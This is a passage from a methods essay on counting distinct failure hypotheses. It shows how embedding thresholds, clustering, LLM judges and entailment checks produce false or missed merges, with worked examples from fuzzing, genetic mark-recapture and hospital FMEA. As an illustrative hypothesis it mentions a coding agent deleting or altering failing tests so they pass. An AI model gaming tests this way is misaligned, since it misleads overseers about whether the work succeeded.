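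This is the same number as in the middle column of the table, but the arithmetic doesn't show that their matches were false. The model may have kept producing the same 200 or so ideas. If the software compared each idea with all earlier ones, a false match rate of 0.5% would be enough to produce the result without any real repetition. If it compared ideas only with those it had kept, the rate would have to be about 2.2%. Either rate is conceivable for ideas that share a topic and a prescribed format. Real repetition and false matches could both have contributed, and someone would have to read a sample of the matched pairs to tell how much each did.

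Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, got a very different result at the same threshold. They asked a version of GPT-4 for products that college students could buy for $50 or less, in batches of 30, with all earlier ideas visible to the model. Each run gave about 1,200 ideas. They compared each idea with all earlier ones using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, then put the number of unique ideas into the Kornish–Ulrich formula. The estimated total was about 3,700 ideas for their basic prompt and 4,700 for a prompt that had the model draft short ideas, make them bolder and more different, and then write them out.

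By the same formula, a total of 3,700 implies that about 15% of the 1,200 ideas were repeats, and 4,700 implies about 12%. A three-percentage-point difference in the share of repeats therefore changes the estimated total by 1,000 ideas. If the basic prompt had continued to 4,000 ideas at the same rate, about 2,400 would have been unique, twelve times as many as Si and colleagues kept.

The two studies used different models, tasks, prompts and encoders, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. A threshold of 0.8 is also stricter for some encoders than for others, because some give unrelated texts higher similarity scores. Meincke and colleagues warn that another encoder could give dramatically different results. Their example of a match is two clothing repair kits for students, one of which also contains fabric adhesive. The similarity is 0.82, so the kits would count as two ideas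 at a threshold of 0.85.

A very low rate of false matches could also produce the estimate of 3,700. If the model's supply of ideas were unlimited, falsely matching 1 in 3,700 pairs, or 0.027%, would give the same total. Such a low rate would be very hard to detect by inspecting random pairs.

### What newer studies measure instead

Both counts describe models their developers have since replaced, and newer studies disagree about whether later models repeat themselves less. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, repeated the task about products for students with models from several companies. Most later models gave more varied lists than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, gave less varied ones and kept proposing desk organisers. This suggests that repetition can come from the model itself and not only from the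 encoder.

Deng and colleagues looked at the first idea from each of ten separate sessions. Ten people's first ideas covered about 14 of the study's categories on average, compared with about nine for GPT-4o and about four for the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since one model can write a varied list but begin every list the same way. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single idea in each of many separate sessions, the ideas were much more alike than those in its long lists. A team that asks the same question in a hundred new sessions may therefore see repeats long before the model runs out of hypotheses.

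The newer studies also test whether embeddings exaggerate how repetitive models are. Under the Universal Sentence Encoder, pairs of student ideas had an average similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.41 for pairs of ideas that GPT-4 produced without examples. Terwiesch and colleagues then had a language model rephrase all the ideas. About 80% of the gap remained, and about 90% remained for ideas that GPT-4 produced after being given examples of good ones. They conclude that the gap mostly reflects differences in content.

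This is good evidence against the simplest version of the wording objection, but it doesn't solve the problem with the kettlebell and the jump rope. Their descriptions share features as well as phrasing, so rephrased versions would still mention the sensors and the app. Deciding whether the shared features make them one idea still requires a merge rule.

Deng and colleagues avoid the threshold by using categories. They had a language model label each fitness idea, then group the labels into broader categories, which they revised by hand. The final scheme has 9 areas of fitness, 9 psychological needs and 10 product forms. Another model then gave every idea one category of each kind, so there are 810 possible combinations (9 × 9 × 10). Each row of the table covers 990 ideas, ten from each of 99 people or model sessions.

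| Source of the ideas | Categories found (of 28) | Combinations found (of 810) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 23 | 89 |
| GPT-4o as well-known fitness entrepreneurs | 27 | 164 |
| GPT-4o as randomly chosen ordinary people | 27 | 208 |

GPT-4o without a persona found 82% of the categories but only 11% of the combinations. Counting categories also makes the gap between sources much smaller. The people produced more than twice as many combinations as the model without a persona, but only 22% more categories. Finding all 810 combinations isn't a realistic target, since many may not describe a sensible product, and even the people found only about a quarter.

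The embedding measures ranked the four sources in the same order as categories did, but the standardised difference between people and the model without a persona was two to three times as large. Embeddings may therefore be adequate for deciding which of several prompts gives more varied hypotheses, since that requires only a ranking. They are less suitable for measuring how many hypotheses a list is missing.

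Counting by category causes its own errors. Any two smart kettlebells for building strength count as one combination if they serve the same psychological need, even if they work in completely different ways. A team that sorted failure hypotheses into a similar grid of cause, act and harm could merge different failures in the same way.

Terwiesch and colleagues also tried a measure that used neither categories nor a threshold. For each of 200 human ideas, they found the most similar idea from the model and subtracted the similarity from 1 to get a distance. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. Some fall was almost guaranteed, because adding ideas can never move the nearest one further away. The small size of the fall is more informative. Even with 1,000 model ideas, the average human idea was only about 0.52 similar to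 its nearest counterpart, far below the 0.8 that earlier studies required for a duplicate.

### Clustering algorithms

A clustering algorithm processes all the embeddings together instead of working through the list in order. This makes the count depend less on the order of the list, but the algorithm's settings can partly determine the count in advance.

The *k-means* algorithm needs the number of clusters, k, before it starts. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns every text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If k is 30, a hundred hypotheses normally come out as 30 classes, whether they describe five failures or 90. Teams can try several values of k and choose the one whose clusters are best separated in the embedding, but those clusters don't necessarily follow the merge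 rule. The number of clusters from k-means is therefore not evidence of how many failures a list contains.

*HDBSCAN* determines the number of clusters from regions where embeddings lie close together. It requires at least two texts per cluster and labels texts outside the clusters as noise, so a hypothesis that only one person thought of can't form a cluster.

The effect can be large even when the algorithm groups the common failures correctly. In the earlier example of 100 hypotheses, the middle level had 30 classes, including 9 singletons and 6 doubletons, with 91% coverage and a Chao1 estimate of about 35. Suppose the team sets the minimum cluster size to three and HDBSCAN correctly recovers every class of three or more. It returns 15 clusters and labels the other 21 hypotheses as noise. If the team discards the noise, it has 15 classes, no singletons and 100% coverage. If the team counts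 each noise hypothesis as a separate class, it has 36 classes, 21 singletons and no doubletons, so coverage is 79% and Chao1 is 36 + (21 × 20)/2, or 246.

*Agglomerative clustering* starts with every text in its own cluster and keeps joining the two closest clusters until the distance between them exceeds a cut-off. The usual versions measure this distance between the clusters' nearest members (which gives connected groups), between their farthest members, or as the average over all pairs of members from the two clusters. Yang and colleagues use this method to group the purposes, mechanisms and implementations of their ideas. They set the cut-off so that 5% of all pairwise distances lie below it.

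Yang and colleagues chose this rule so that the groups would adapt to different topics. They don't use it to count distinct ideas, and it would be a poor way to do so, because in a list of 100 hypotheses about 248 pairs would lie below the cut-off whether the list contained many duplicates or none. The algorithm would always merge at least the closest pair, so even a list without duplicates would appear to contain some. In their own tests, the method did worst, at 69%, when the variants differed only in implementation, largely because the original and both variants often fell into the same implementation cluster.

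### A language model as the judge

A language model can accept a merge rule written in plain words, so it could in principle treat "too often" and "too rarely" as different failures and recognise "reward hacking" in a teacher's description. But asking about every pair takes many model calls, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the answers can change between runs, or when items are added or reordered.

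De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, analyzed interview transcripts with a procedure that needs fewer model queries than comparing every pair of codes. GPT-3.5 read one interview at a time and wrote about 15 codes, each with a short description. The same model then checked whether each code conveyed the same idea as any code on a list of unique codes from earlier interviews. If none matched, the new code was added to the list. This takes one query per code, so 534 codes need about 500 queries instead of more than 142,000.

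Ten interviews with people who teach data science gave 135 codes, which the judge reduced to 53 unique codes. Another 39 interviews with software engineers gave 534 codes, which it reduced to 66. De Paoli and Mathis expected the number of unique codes to level off, but in both sets it grew roughly linearly. They still argue for a form of saturation, because the ratio of unique codes to all codes fell to 0.39 in the first set and 0.12 in the second.

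But the ratio of unique to total codes falls even when each later interview adds the same number of new codes. It starts at 1 because every code from the first interview is new. Suppose the first interview with an engineer gives 11 codes, the figure De Paoli and Mathis use as an example. The other 38 interviews then contribute 55 unique codes out of 523. If each contributed an equal share, about 1.4 unique codes out of 13.8, the ratio would be 0.18 after ten interviews, 0.14 after 20 and 0.12 after 39. De Paoli and Mathis describe a similar curve, which almost flattens by the twentieth interview and approaches about 0.1, so a constant rate of discovery is enough to explain it.

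The curve flattens at the share of codes that are still new. A ratio that settles near 0.1 means about one code in ten is new, however many interviews the team has read. If the codes were running out, the ratio would keep falling towards zero. A team that uses this ratio for failure hypotheses could stop when the curve looks flat, even though every round still brings as many new failures as the one before.

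De Paoli and Mathis suggest that the straight line appears because a few dozen interviews draw on a very large set of possible codes. Their simulation assumes that all codes are equally likely, but under that assumption the explanation doesn't fit the interviews with engineers. With 300 possible codes, for example, 534 draws would give about 250 unique codes, not 66. Some codes must be far more common than others, or the judge must have made mistakes.

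Missed merges could produce the straight line by themselves. If the judge failed to recognise one repeat in ten, each interview would add about 1.4 false new codes, even after the engineers had stopped saying anything new. The procedure itself also causes some missed merges. The model compares codes only with those from earlier interviews, so two versions of the same code from one interview can both join the list. False merges have the opposite effect. As the list of unique codes grows, so does the chance that a new code resembles one closely enough for the judge to reject it.

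De Paoli and Mathis checked the 66 codes with an encoder and found no pair with a similarity of exactly 1. That rules out identical codes but not paraphrases, which almost always score below 1. The check also covered only the codes the judge had kept, so it couldn't reveal false merges among the 468 codes the judge had discarded.

The judge's output also shows only whether a match exists, not which code matched, so nobody can tell how many codes belong to each class. Without the numbers of singletons and doubletons, a team can't calculate coverage or Chao1. Including the matching code in the output would take almost no extra work and would also let a reader check the judge's decisions.

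### Grouping by mutual entailment

A stricter test is to ask a language model whether one text *entails* another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Under *mutual entailment*, two texts belong to the same class only if each entails the other. McCabe and colleagues use this rule to group a model's answers to factual questions. Their software judges pairs of answers and assigns answers to classes one at a time, so the result can depend on the order of the answers, as it can with the facilitator described earlier.

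Mutual entailment should keep opposites apart, since "the model refuses too often" doesn't entail "the model refuses too rarely". It also separates general hypotheses from specific ones. "The agent deletes the failing tests" entails "the agent tampers with the tests", but the reverse doesn't hold, because tampering could mean changing the expected values. An engineer may want to keep these two hypotheses separate. But if the expert who wrote the general one was also thinking of deletion and gave less detail, the two should have been merged.

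Accepting entailment in one direction would solve that problem, but it could put many specific hypotheses in the same class as a vague one. Deleting tests and changing their values, for example, both entail tampering. The vaguest statement on the list would then have a large influence on the count.

After the hypotheses are grouped into classes, McCabe and colleagues estimate the total number of classes with the coverage-based formula from earlier, S divided by 1 − f1/n. They usually work with ten answers per question, and with so few, one error can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose ten hypotheses form six classes, including four singletons and one doubleton. The estimated total is 6/0.6, or 10. If the entailment check fails to match the two hypotheses in the doubleton, there are seven classes and six singletons, and the estimate rises to 7/0.4, or 17.5.

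McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with a second one that uses degrees of entailment instead of a yes or no for each pair. The texts are points in a network, and the strength of each link is the model's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. A calculation on the whole network then gives the number of classes, which can be fractional. Two texts count as two classes if their entailment probability is 0, one if it is 1, and about 1.33 if it is 0.5 (assuming that each text fully entails itself). The combined method uses the larger of the two estimates, or the network estimate alone when every answer is a singleton and the coverage-based formula fails.

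In tests with five small open models and four sets of questions, the combined estimate was among the best of eleven methods at flagging wrong answers. A model that gives many different answers to a factual question is often wrong, so even a rough count of classes is a useful warning. An accurate total is harder to establish because nobody knows how many different answers a model could give. McCabe and colleagues also took the classes as fixed and did not compare other ways of grouping answers. They note that their measure of variety may be too high if the grouping step often separates answers that differ only in minor wording.

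## How large are the errors where duplicates can be checked?

The false-match rates in the earlier calculations were assumptions, because nobody knows how many different failures a list of hypotheses describes. In a few other settings, researchers can list every correct answer in advance or test whether two items are the same. These settings show how much matching errors can change a count. They also show, even with perfect matching, that a language model can start repeating itself long before it runs out of answers.

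### HypoSpace: puzzles with a known number of answers

In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles with several correct answers and counted how many each model found. In one kind of puzzle, the model is told which squares of a grid hold blocks, as seen from above, and proposes a height for each stack. If three squares hold blocks and a stack can be up to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, valid answers. In another, the model is told how a trait in two parents relates to a trait in their offspring and proposes a logical formula that fits. In a third, it proposes diagrams of cause and effect.

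Software lists all the valid answers and checks each proposal against the observations, so no person or model has to judge. Chen and colleagues then calculate three rates:

- *Validity* is the share of the model's answers that fit the observations.
- *Uniqueness* is the share of its answers that don't repeat an earlier one, whether or not they are valid.
- *Recovery* is the number of different valid answers it found, divided by the number that exist.

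If a puzzle had 27 valid answers and a model gave the same one 27 times, its validity would be 100% but its recovery would be 1/27, or about 4%.

The researchers asked for as many answers as there were valid hypotheses, so a perfect model would reach a recovery of 100%. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. On the stacking puzzles with 27 valid answers, recovery ranged from 6.0% to 99.8%. The logical formulas were harder, and recovery fell as the researchers allowed more kinds of formula:

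| Level of the formula puzzles | Highest recovery | Lowest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 29.0% |
| Extended | 72.3% | 14.9% |
| Full | 48.0% | 11.0% |

At the full level, the models with the highest and lowest recovery had almost the same validity, 65.1% and 66.6%, so they would have looked about equal on validity alone. They differed in how often they repeated themselves, with valid repeats making up about 17% of the highest-recovery model's answers and about 56% of the lowest-recovery model's.

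A model would repeat some answers even if it had no bias towards particular ones. If 65.1% of answers are valid, and each valid answer is an independent random pick from a long list, the expected recovery is 1 − e^(−0.651), or about 48%, which is what the best model achieved. The same calculation gives about 49% for the weakest model, which achieved only 11.0%. Chen and colleagues call the decline *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps returning to the same few answers. That describes the weakest model well. The best model repeated itself about as often as random picking would, although its prompt included its earlier answers and it could have avoided them. The comparison is rough because the published rates are averages over many puzzles.

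Chen and colleagues also calculate how slowly a model with favourites finds the rest. If K favourite hypotheses make up a share α of its answers, then N answers contain on average at most

K + N(1 − α)

different hypotheses. Suppose ten favourites make up 99% of the answers. A thousand answers then contain on average no more than 20 different hypotheses. If 200 valid ones exist, the model has found at most 10% of them, yet about 99% of its further answers will be repeats. A team that used a run rule or Good–Turing coverage would stop long before this point. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend changing how the model chooses its answers over simply asking for more.

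The software applies its merge rule exactly, so false and missed merges don't affect these results. But the number of valid answers, and therefore whether a list of hypotheses is complete, still depends on the rule. For the formulas, the software treats "x and y" and "y and x" as the same hypothesis, but counts "x" and "x and (x or y)" as different, although they always give the same result. If formulas with the same results counted as one, two true-or-false inputs would allow at most 16 hypotheses, however long the formulas became.

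A team that collects failure hypotheses has no such list, so it can't calculate recovery.

### Crashes checked against bug fixes

Fuzzing provides a direct test of automatic merging, because later repairs to a program can show which crashes came from the same bug. For *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, researchers collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a tool that makes function names in compiled programs readable. They then built 812 versions of the tool from its development history and ran every input on each version to find the change that stopped each crash. Apart from a small number of inputs that still crashed the current version or had no clear explanation, the crashes came from nine bugs.

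AFL, a widely used fuzzing tool, groups crashes by the route the program takes through its code. A crash counts as new if its route includes a step that no earlier crash took, or lacks a step that all earlier crashes took. This rule gave 57,044 "unique" crashes, more than 6,000 per bug. The researchers also grouped the crashes by their last three function calls, which gave 595 groups, or about 66 per bug. Under both rules, most errors were failures to merge crashes caused by the same bug, which greatly inflated the count.

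Grouping by function calls also caused false merges. About 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One of the nine bugs had only two crashing inputs, and both were grouped with crashes from other bugs. A developer who kept one crash from each group could have missed this bug, so a list can be 66 times too long and still leave out a real bug.

The inflation also affected a comparison between tools. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found many more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10^−10) but only slightly more bugs, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Comparing two ways of eliciting failure hypotheses by the number of supposedly distinct answers could exaggerate the difference between them in the same way.

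Later comparisons still use function calls to tell crashes apart. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) reports that one tool found 264 crashes with distinct call sequences and another found eight on the same image-compression program, and it presents these crashes as bugs found. It counts two crashes as duplicates only if their whole call sequences match, which splits crashes more finely than a rule based on three calls. The first tool may well have found more bugs, but there is little reason to believe it found 33 times as many.

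No single number of calls works for every program. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), some tools therefore give each crash a major and a minor label so that developers can group crashes broadly or narrowly.

Even the count of nine bugs depends on the researchers' decision to split one recorded change into five fixes. Without that split, there would have been five bugs, and the 595 groups would have averaged 119 per bug. The result also comes from one program, although the researchers cite another study that found overcounting in other programs.

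Three of the nine bugs caused about 98% of the crashes. A method could therefore group nearly every crash correctly and still fail on the other six bugs. *FuzzerAid* (2022), which also uses developers' repairs to check its crash groups, limits this problem by taking at most 250 crashes from each bug. An error rate for hypotheses would need similar care, because a reader who recognises every paraphrase of the most common failure may still misjudge the rare ones.

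The factor of 66 applies only to crashes, so it shouldn't be used to correct a list of hypotheses. The reason for the inflation is more likely to carry over. Both automatic rules separated crashes by details irrelevant to the repair, such as which part of the program had called the faulty function, and hypotheses contain incidental details too. If one expert imagines an agent deleting tests at a bank and another imagines the same at a hospital, software may count two failures where an engineer would need one fix. A team could check this for a coding agent by applying the fix, but not for a failure that nobody knows how to reproduce.

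### Estimating a total from two lists

If two teams work separately, the overlap between their lists gives another estimate of the total. Let N be the number of failures that exist, n1 and n2 the numbers on the two lists, and m the number of matches. The second team has found a share n2/N of all failures. If it is equally likely to find any of them, it should also have found about this share of the first team's list, so m/n1 ≈ n2/N. Rearranging gives

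N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose each team has 50 hypotheses and 20 of them truly match. The next table shows what happens when the person comparing the lists misses ten matches or adds ten false ones.

| Matches recognised (m) | Distinct failures on the two lists | Estimated total (N) | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (ten missed) | 90 | 250 | 36% |
| 20 (correct) | 80 | 125 | 64% |
| 30 (ten false) | 70 | about 83 | 84% |

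Either error changes the number of distinct failures by ten, or 12.5%. But the missed matches double the estimated total, while the false ones reduce it by only a third, because the estimate divides by m, the number of matches. If a reader recognises only a share r of the true matches and makes no other errors, the estimate is 1/r times what it would be if they had recognised them all.

False matches are easier to make than missed ones, however. In this example, two lists of 50 form 2,500 pairs, of which 20 match and 2,480 don't. Wrongly accepting 0.4% of the non-matching pairs adds about ten matches, whereas missing ten means overlooking half of the true ones. Software with a loose threshold is therefore likely to underestimate the total, while a strict reader is likely to overestimate it.

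The formula also requires the two lists to be independent. If some failures are so obvious that both teams name them, m is large and the estimate is too low. If one team consists of lawyers and the other of engineers, m is small and the estimate is too high, even when every match is correct.

### DNA errors and animals that don't exist

Biologists use this reasoning to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals in a first sample and count how many reappear in a second. For species that are hard to catch, they can collect hair or droppings and identify each animal by its DNA, usually read at a limited number of places called markers. Each distinct DNA profile counts as one animal.

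Both kinds of merge error occur. *Accurate recapture identification for genetic mark–recapture studies with error-tolerant likelihood-based match calling* explains that a misread marker can make a known animal look new, so biologists miss a recapture and overestimate the population. If they read too few informative markers, two animals can have the same profile, which creates a false recapture and may make the estimate too low. Reading more markers helps tell animals apart but creates more chances to misread one.

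If the laboratory misreads each marker 1% of the time, independently, and accepts a match only when all ten markers agree, two samples from the same animal match about 82% of the time (0.99^20), and the two-list estimate is about 22% too high. With 20 markers, they match about 67% of the time, and the estimate is about 49% too high.

Real error rates can be much higher. *Non-Invasive Genetic Mark-Recapture as a Means to Study Population Sizes*, a six-year study of otters, reported yearly error rates of 44% to 51%, compared with 17% to 32% in four other otter studies. These figures describe errors that the researchers found and removed. They repeated the analysis of samples up to 26 times, but statistical tests still indicated that some errors remained. They were mainly concerned about missed matches, which create what they call "ghost individuals", and they consider it crucial to use population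 estimates that allow for such errors.

Ghosts can also make the most cautious figure too high. *Using pedigree reconstruction to estimate population size* describes the number of distinct DNA profiles as an estimate of the minimum population, but enough misread samples could give more profiles than there are animals. Likewise, the number of distinct failure hypotheses is a safe minimum only if missed merges (duplicates counted separately) don't outnumber false merges (different hypotheses counted as one). Chao1, which is supposed to be a lower bound, needs the same condition.

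The trade-off between few and many markers also applies to merge rules. Suppose a form records the cause, trigger, act, harm and remedy of each hypothesis, and two people who have the same failure in mind fill in each field the same way 90% of the time. A rule that requires all five fields to agree will find only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the true matches, and the two-list estimate will be about 69% too high. Requiring only one field to agree would find most of the missing matches but also merge many different failures.

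But a laboratory can retest a sample, and the sample came from a real otter. Rereading two hypotheses can't show what the experts who wrote them had in mind.

### Two hospital teams

The closest published parallel to failure hypotheses about AI comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in hospitals, where a team maps a process, lists what could go wrong at each step and scores every failure. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had two teams analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin in adult patients. Each team had seven members and met four times for 90 minutes.

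Each team listed exactly 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists. Shebl gives this as 17 out of a combined total of 100, which counts each shared failure twice. The overlap is about 20% of the roughly 83 distinct failures, and each team found about a third of the other's list. The two-list formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures.

Several matches depended on the merge rule. The teams wrote at different levels of detail, so Shebl sometimes matched one failure on one list with two or three on the other. For example, the first team listed a wrong rate and a wrong route of administration separately, while the second had one entry for failing to give the drug correctly. The first team's "not finding the doctor to write prescription" matched three of the second team's entries about doctors who fail to write one. If each such set counts as one failure, the lists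 have 49 and 48 entries, and the estimated total is about 138.

A stricter reader could reject two of the 17 matches because the paired failures need different remedies. Shebl matched a missing doctor with a doctor who forgets the prescription, and a failure to check existing laboratory results with a failure to send a sample to the laboratory. With 15 matches, the estimated total rises to about 163.

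Nobody independently checked the matches, so we can't tell whether missed matches outnumbered false ones. But most of the difference between the lists is probably real. Even if Shebl had overlooked a third of the true matches, each team would have found only about half of the other's failures. The teams also had different expertise. The first included a laboratory manager and mapped laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the second had four pharmacists and mapped pharmacy review twice. Such differences reduce the overlap and make the two-list estimate too high.

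The teams also disagreed about how dangerous the matching failures were. They scored each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. None of the 17 shared failures got the same result from both teams. Giving the drug to the wrong patient scored 12 from one team and 168 from the other.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved a wrong route written on the patient's drug chart. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources of information beyond their own experience and knowledge.

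That conclusion seems sensible, but the share of 13 out of 22, or 59%, also depends on a merge rule. A patient can miss a dose because the drug is out of stock, because nobody has inserted the tube for giving it, or because the nurse doesn't know about the prescription. Both teams had listed all three. If an incident matches any hypothesis with the same consequence, the teams may have anticipated the omitted doses, and the share rises to as much as 20 out of 22, or 91%. If a wrong route on the chart also counts as the wrong route of administration that the first team listed, the share could reach 100%.

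For AI failures, a team could likewise compare its hypotheses with incidents that occur later. The comparison would reveal failures that no member thought of, while the two-list formula can't reveal failures that neither team would ever name. But the team would have to choose the rule for matching incidents to hypotheses before it saw the incidents, because otherwise it could broaden the rule until its list appeared complete. Incident reports are also incomplete, so even matching a high share of the reported incidents would not prove that the list was complete.

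### Usability problems without a correct answer

Usability researchers, who watch people use software and describe what goes wrong, also have to merge descriptions before they can count problems. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, asked 52 novice evaluators to match the same set of descriptions from three studies in which users had thought aloud. The evaluators used one of four techniques:

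- They matched problems that had similar solutions.
- They grouped the problems as part of setting priorities for the owner of the software.
- They used a published model for comparing structured problem reports.
- They used the User Action Framework, a published scheme for classifying usability problems.

The technique changed how many problems the evaluators grouped, how many they left as unique, and which descriptions they matched. The evaluators reported paying attention to different things. They all had the same descriptions, so new evidence can't explain the differences between techniques.

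Hornbæk and Frøkjær warn that these differences could make findings in usability research less reliable, because most comparisons of evaluation methods use matching to measure how much methods and evaluators overlap. If one study matches problems by solution and another uses a classification scheme, the second might report less overlap even if its evaluators had seen the same problems. The two-list formula would then give the second study a higher total.

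The study has no equivalent of the bug fixes for cxxfilt, so it can't show which technique made more false merges or missed more true ones. In separate work on evaluator agreement, Hornbæk proposes treating matching as a way to make sense of usability problems, without assuming that a correct matching exists. This view suits hypotheses about slow social harms, which are hard to test, better than hypotheses about the coding agent, which an engineer can check by applying a fix.

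## How can a completeness claim be made testable?

Suppose a team reports that its list of failures is 91% complete. Nobody can show that the claim is wrong if the team can decide afterwards which failures count as the same. To make the claim testable, the team has to state its rule for merging failures, measure how well it applied that rule, and say which result would count against the claim.

### Fixing the rule before the first answer

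The team should write and date its merge rule before it collects any answers, and should base the rule on the decision the list will inform. For example, if the list will be used to build tests, the team could count two hypotheses as the same when one test would detect both.

That rule still has two problems. A broad enough test detects everything, and several tests may detect the same hypothesis, so it can match two others that don't match each other. An ordered list of specific tests fixes both. For the coding agent, the list might start with comparing the test files with the originals, checking the log for a test run, and trying new inputs. Each hypothesis goes in the class of the first test that would detect it. If no test would, the team adds one at the end, which creates a new class without moving the earlier hypotheses.

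Spangher and colleagues also tie their count to a measurement, counting a prompt fragment only if it repeatably and significantly changes the model's behavior. This removes fragments that make no difference, but they still use word overlap to decide which of the remaining fragments are the same.

The stopping rule also needs a date. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (2018) describes a proposal to analyse a set number of interviews, such as ten, and stop once a further set number, such as three, brings nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) offers a method that researchers can use during or after data collection. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* (2026), a study of aged-care homes, applies this method by dividing the number of new codes in each run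 of interviews by the number of codes in the initial set. The usual sign of saturation is a result of 5% or less.

This percentage is a share of the codes already found, not of the new answers, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a team applies the test to single hypotheses instead of interviews, with the 100 hypotheses about the coding agent as the initial set and runs of five. The fine level has 80 classes and 32% coverage, so the next five answers should bring three or four new classes. That is 3.75% or 5% of 80, so the list would pass as saturated even though about two in three answers are still new. With runs of ten, it would probably fail, at about 8.5%. A team could therefore fix every number in advance and still choose a test that is too easy to pass.

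### Reporting several levels

A rule that suits the people who build tests may not suit a manager or an insurer, so the team should report coverage and the estimated total at several levels. In the three-level example, coverage was 100%, 91% or 32%, depending on the level. If software did the merging, the team should also repeat the count at several similarity thresholds, such as 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, to check whether the verdict depends on the exact threshold.

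But a table with many results lets anyone quote the most flattering one, so the team should name its main level of granularity in advance and choose the level that the decision requires.

Some lists are too short to estimate a total from at any level of granularity. McCabe and colleagues calculate that ten answers will probably miss at least one class if there are more than four, assuming that a few classes are common and the rest increasingly rare. Reporting several levels also doesn't reveal merging errors, since the same overlooked paraphrase can affect every row of the table.

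### Auditing the merges

To estimate those errors, people can label a sample of pairs as same or different under the written rule. The team should sample separately from the merged pairs, the unmerged pairs just below the threshold, and the rest, because a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of obviously different pairs.

Suppose software produced the middle level of the example, with 9 singletons, 6 doubletons and 15 larger classes of five or six hypotheses each. It merged 176 of the 4,950 pairs and left 4,774 apart. A reader labels 150 of the 300 unmerged pairs closest to the threshold and finds that 6 should have been merged, which suggests 12 among the 300. The reader also labels 200 of the other 4,474 unmerged pairs and finds no errors. Pooling the two samples would give too much weight to the pairs near the threshold. The pooled rate of 6 errors in 350 pairs, applied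 to all 4,774 unmerged pairs, would give an estimate of about 82 missed pairs.

Finding no errors in 200 distant pairs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 65 errors among the 4,474. Paraphrases can score far below a threshold, as the two suggestions to eat fruit did, so the team can't assume that the distant pairs are all different.

Checking hypotheses is a more efficient way to test coverage than checking pairs, because coverage depends only on the number of singletons. A reader can compare each of the 9 singletons with every other class, which takes 225 comparisons. Suppose 2 of them turn out to belong to larger classes. The reader then takes 45 of the 91 hypotheses that are grouped with others, checks whether each belongs in its class or in any other, and finds 2 that should be singletons. At that rate, there would be about 4 among all 91. The corrected number of singletons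 is 9 − 2 + 4, or 11, and coverage falls from 91% to 89%.

The sample of 45 leaves anything from 2 to 11 hidden singletons plausible, so coverage could be between 82% and 91%. That range covers only the uncertainty about merging. Chance also affects which hypotheses people happened to give, and a standard approximation for the resulting standard error of coverage is

√[f1(1 − f1/n) + 2·f2] / n.

The standard error here is about 5 percentage points. Widening the range by about two standard errors at each end gives 72% to almost 100%. This range is cautious because it combines the extremes of both uncertainties, but it describes the evidence better than "91%" alone.

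The correction is only as accurate as the reader's judgments, so two readers should work independently. If they disagree often, the team should report a separate result for each.

### Corrections from record linkage

Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they match a person's census and survey records. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) calls a missed match a false negative and a wrong match a false positive. Agencies can measure both errors by having people inspect a random sample of record pairs, but this is expensive.

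Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, uses such a check to correct the two-list estimate. If a is the estimated number of missed matches and b the estimated number of false ones, the formula becomes

N = n1 × n2 / (m + a − b).

Suppose two teams have 50 hypotheses each and software finds 20 matches between the lists, which gives an estimated total of 125. A reader rechecks 25 hypotheses from the first list and finds four missed matches and one false one. Doubling these to represent all 50 gives a = 8 missed matches and b = 2 false ones, so the corrected number of matches is 26 and the estimated total falls to about 96. Because the reader checked only half the list, the 95% range for the total is about 78 to 126, and it would be wider if it also allowed for chance in what the teams wrote.

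Račinskij tested the correction on simulated populations of 1,000. When software missed 5% of true matches and made few false ones, the uncorrected total was 4.5% too high, while the corrected total was off by about 0.1% or less. The corrected total was less precise than an estimate with perfect matching. Račinskij describes its standard error as two to three times as large, but the published results range from about 1.9 to 5.3 times. The simulation also relies on the recheck finding every error, which a reader of one-line hypotheses can't guarantee.

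Some methods need no readers. If one list contains everybody exactly once, each record on the other list should have exactly one match. If a record has none, a match was missed, and if it has three, at least two are false. Dasylva and colleagues model the number of matches per record to estimate the error rates, and extend the method to two incomplete lists. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) doesn't sort pairs into matches and non-matches, so it needs no threshold, but it still needs a statistical model of how records match. These methods suit hypotheses poorly, because the lists are short and one vague statement may correspond to several specific ones.

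### Planting known pairs

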